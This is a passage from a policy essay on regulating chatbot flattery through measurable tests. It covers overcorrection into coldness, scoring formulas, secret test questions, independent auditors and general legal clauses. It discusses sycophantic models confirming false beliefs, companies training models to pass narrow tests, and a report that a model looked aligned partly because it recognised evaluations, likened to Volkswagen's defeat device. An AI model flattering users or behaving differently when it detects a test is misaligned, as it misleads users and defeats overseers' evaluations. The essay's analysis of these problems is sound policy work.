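This supports the view that companies should teach models principles and not just train them on examples, though other results are mixed. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training can adopt different values if they first read documents explaining different sets of principles. OpenAI tested a related method in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* and found that documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems made little difference to a model's behavior in realistic conversations and tasks.

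None of these experiments tested a rule against flattery, and results on blackmail in a fictional office may not predict whether a model will praise a weak essay. Kutasov and colleagues themselves consider it sensible to train directly on a problem when it is narrow. Confirming a false medicine dose is a fairly narrow problem, but "sycophancy" covers much more, so a company that trained on one published test of it could easily get the same result as was seen with the dilemmas.

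OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 is more encouraging. The company used sycophancy scores as a reward in training, so improvement on its own test is weak evidence of improvement elsewhere. But the model's system card also reports results from a sample of real conversations in early trials. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o in conversations with free users and 75 percent less common in those with paying users. The improvement seems to have carried over from the test to ordinary use. OpenAI chose the definition of sycophancy in both cases, though, and the figures don't measure forms that fall outside it.

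### Needless disagreement and coldness

A company can also overcorrect the measured behavior. A model that never agrees with anyone would get a perfect score on a test that counts only agreement with false claims.

Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal showed a version of this problem in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024). They trained models to resist misleading arguments, to accept good ones, or to do both. Models trained only to resist became worse at accepting valid corrections, and those trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall results. One-sided training can therefore cause needless disagreement, but companies can avoid this by training for both.

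The evidence on coldness is less direct. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to sound warmer. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they confirmed users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained to sound colder did not become less accurate in the same way. The study doesn't show that a less sycophantic model has to be cold, but a company under pressure to reduce sycophancy might conclude that coldness is safer. The reply that told a recruiter he had caused real harm was both sympathetic and critical.

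About a week after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI announced that it was making the model warmer because users had found it too formal, and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Commercial pressure may therefore protect adults from excessively cold chatbots. It would protect children less if companies responded to large penalties by removing praise altogether.

The choice of metric affects this risk. The formula that Vennemeyer and colleagues use, max(0, P − W), counts only praise (P) beyond what is warranted (W), so a tutor that never praises scores a perfect 0, even when a pupil has written an excellent paragraph. If the agency scored |P − W| instead, withholding 3 points of deserved praise would count as much as adding 3 points of undeserved praise. That would be a sensible change to the measurement, but neither state's law requires a chatbot to praise anyone. An agency could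 therefore use the second score to warn a company about overcorrection, but not to penalize it.

### Making a narrow test harder to exploit

The simplest remedy is to keep the test questions secret or change them often. A company could still know what the rule forbids, just as a driver knows the traffic laws without knowing the route of a driving test. The agency could publish its scoring method in advance and release old questions after each round so outsiders could check them. If a chatbot overpraised 2 percent of the published essays and 14 percent of new ones of similar quality, the difference would suggest that the company had trained it for the test.

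New questions make scores harder to compare, though. Gupta and colleagues found that even small changes in wording can shift the gap between two models. An agency would have to run the old and new questions on the same models before it could say that a model had become worse.

Secrecy also fails if the model can tell that it is being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, partly because the model had become much better at recognizing them. Volkswagen deliberately built similar behavior into its diesel cars, whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for chatbots is to score a random sample of real conversations, which gives the model no test to recognize but requires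 the company's logs and careful protection of users' privacy.

Outside testers help only if the company can't choose a lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. California could adopt the same arrangement for its chatbot audits, but auditors there would also have to agree on what disproportionate praise is, which is harder than measuring emissions.

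Complaints can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor way to detect flattery. People in the studies by Cheng and colleagues preferred the sycophantic replies, so few of them would have complained. A partial solution is for outside groups to look for violations themselves, as the privacy group noyb did with cookie banners. In May 2021, noyb sent draft complaints to 500 websites that used the same banner supplier, telling each site's owner what was wrong before involving a regulator. By August, 42 percent of the sites had fixed their problems. Teachers' and parents' groups could do something similar with chatbot transcripts, since a teacher may notice bad feedback that a pupil enjoyed.

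The last remedy is to supplement the metric with a general clause, so that a company that passes the test can still be liable for the same kind of conduct in another form. New York City may soon provide a new example. According to WilmerHale, the city's consumer agency must now complete a lengthy rulemaking before it can challenge a practice as unconscionable. A bill introduced on November 12, 2026, would let the agency act faster against any practice that "unfairly takes advantage of" a consumer's lack of knowledge, experience or capacity. The city's consumer law covers the sale of goods and services, so the bill wouldn't fix the problems with the hiring audits.

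A general clause gives companies a reason to keep reducing excessive agreement with users even when the agency measures only flattery. But that reason is weak if nobody expects the clause to be enforced, and the vagueness problem returns if enforcement is severe. A legislature could limit both difficulties by imposing fines only for failing the published test and using the general clause only to order changes. The law would also have to say that passing the test is evidence of compliance, not a complete defense. Otherwise a company could escape the general clause by training its model to pass the test.

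### Whether partial compliance is better than none

Supporters of measurable rules can accept most of this and still think the rules are worthwhile, because incomplete improvements can still help people. If a company stops its chatbot from confirming wrong medicine doses, some users will avoid serious injury, even if the chatbot keeps telling students that weak essays are excellent.

The evidence from cookie banners mostly supports narrow rules. Pre-ticked boxes almost disappeared, reject buttons became common, and the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues suggests that these buttons affect what people agree to. Many compliant banners still steer visitors, but a bright accept button beside a dull reject button gives them more choice than no reject button at all. Regulators also dealt with these designs one at a time, so they could add a rule on button color next.

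The strongest reply is that a good score on a narrow test can falsely reassure people, and the more they rely on it, the more harm the untested behavior can do. Gerchick and colleagues quote a seller of hiring software who wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version lacked basic information about applicants. A parent who reads that a chatbot passed the state's flattery test might reasonably trust it to be honest about a quarrel at school, even though the test didn't cover such conversations. In California, an operator could also cite good scores as evidence that it took reasonable measures.

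Partial compliance can also be worse than none if the fix does damage, as when a tutor stops encouraging struggling pupils. Agencies can check for this fairly easily by including work that deserves praise in the test. Checking whether a company has moved effort away from agreement is harder, because it requires a measure of agreement from before the rule took effect. Both states' flattery clauses take effect in 2027, so there is little time left to collect that baseline.
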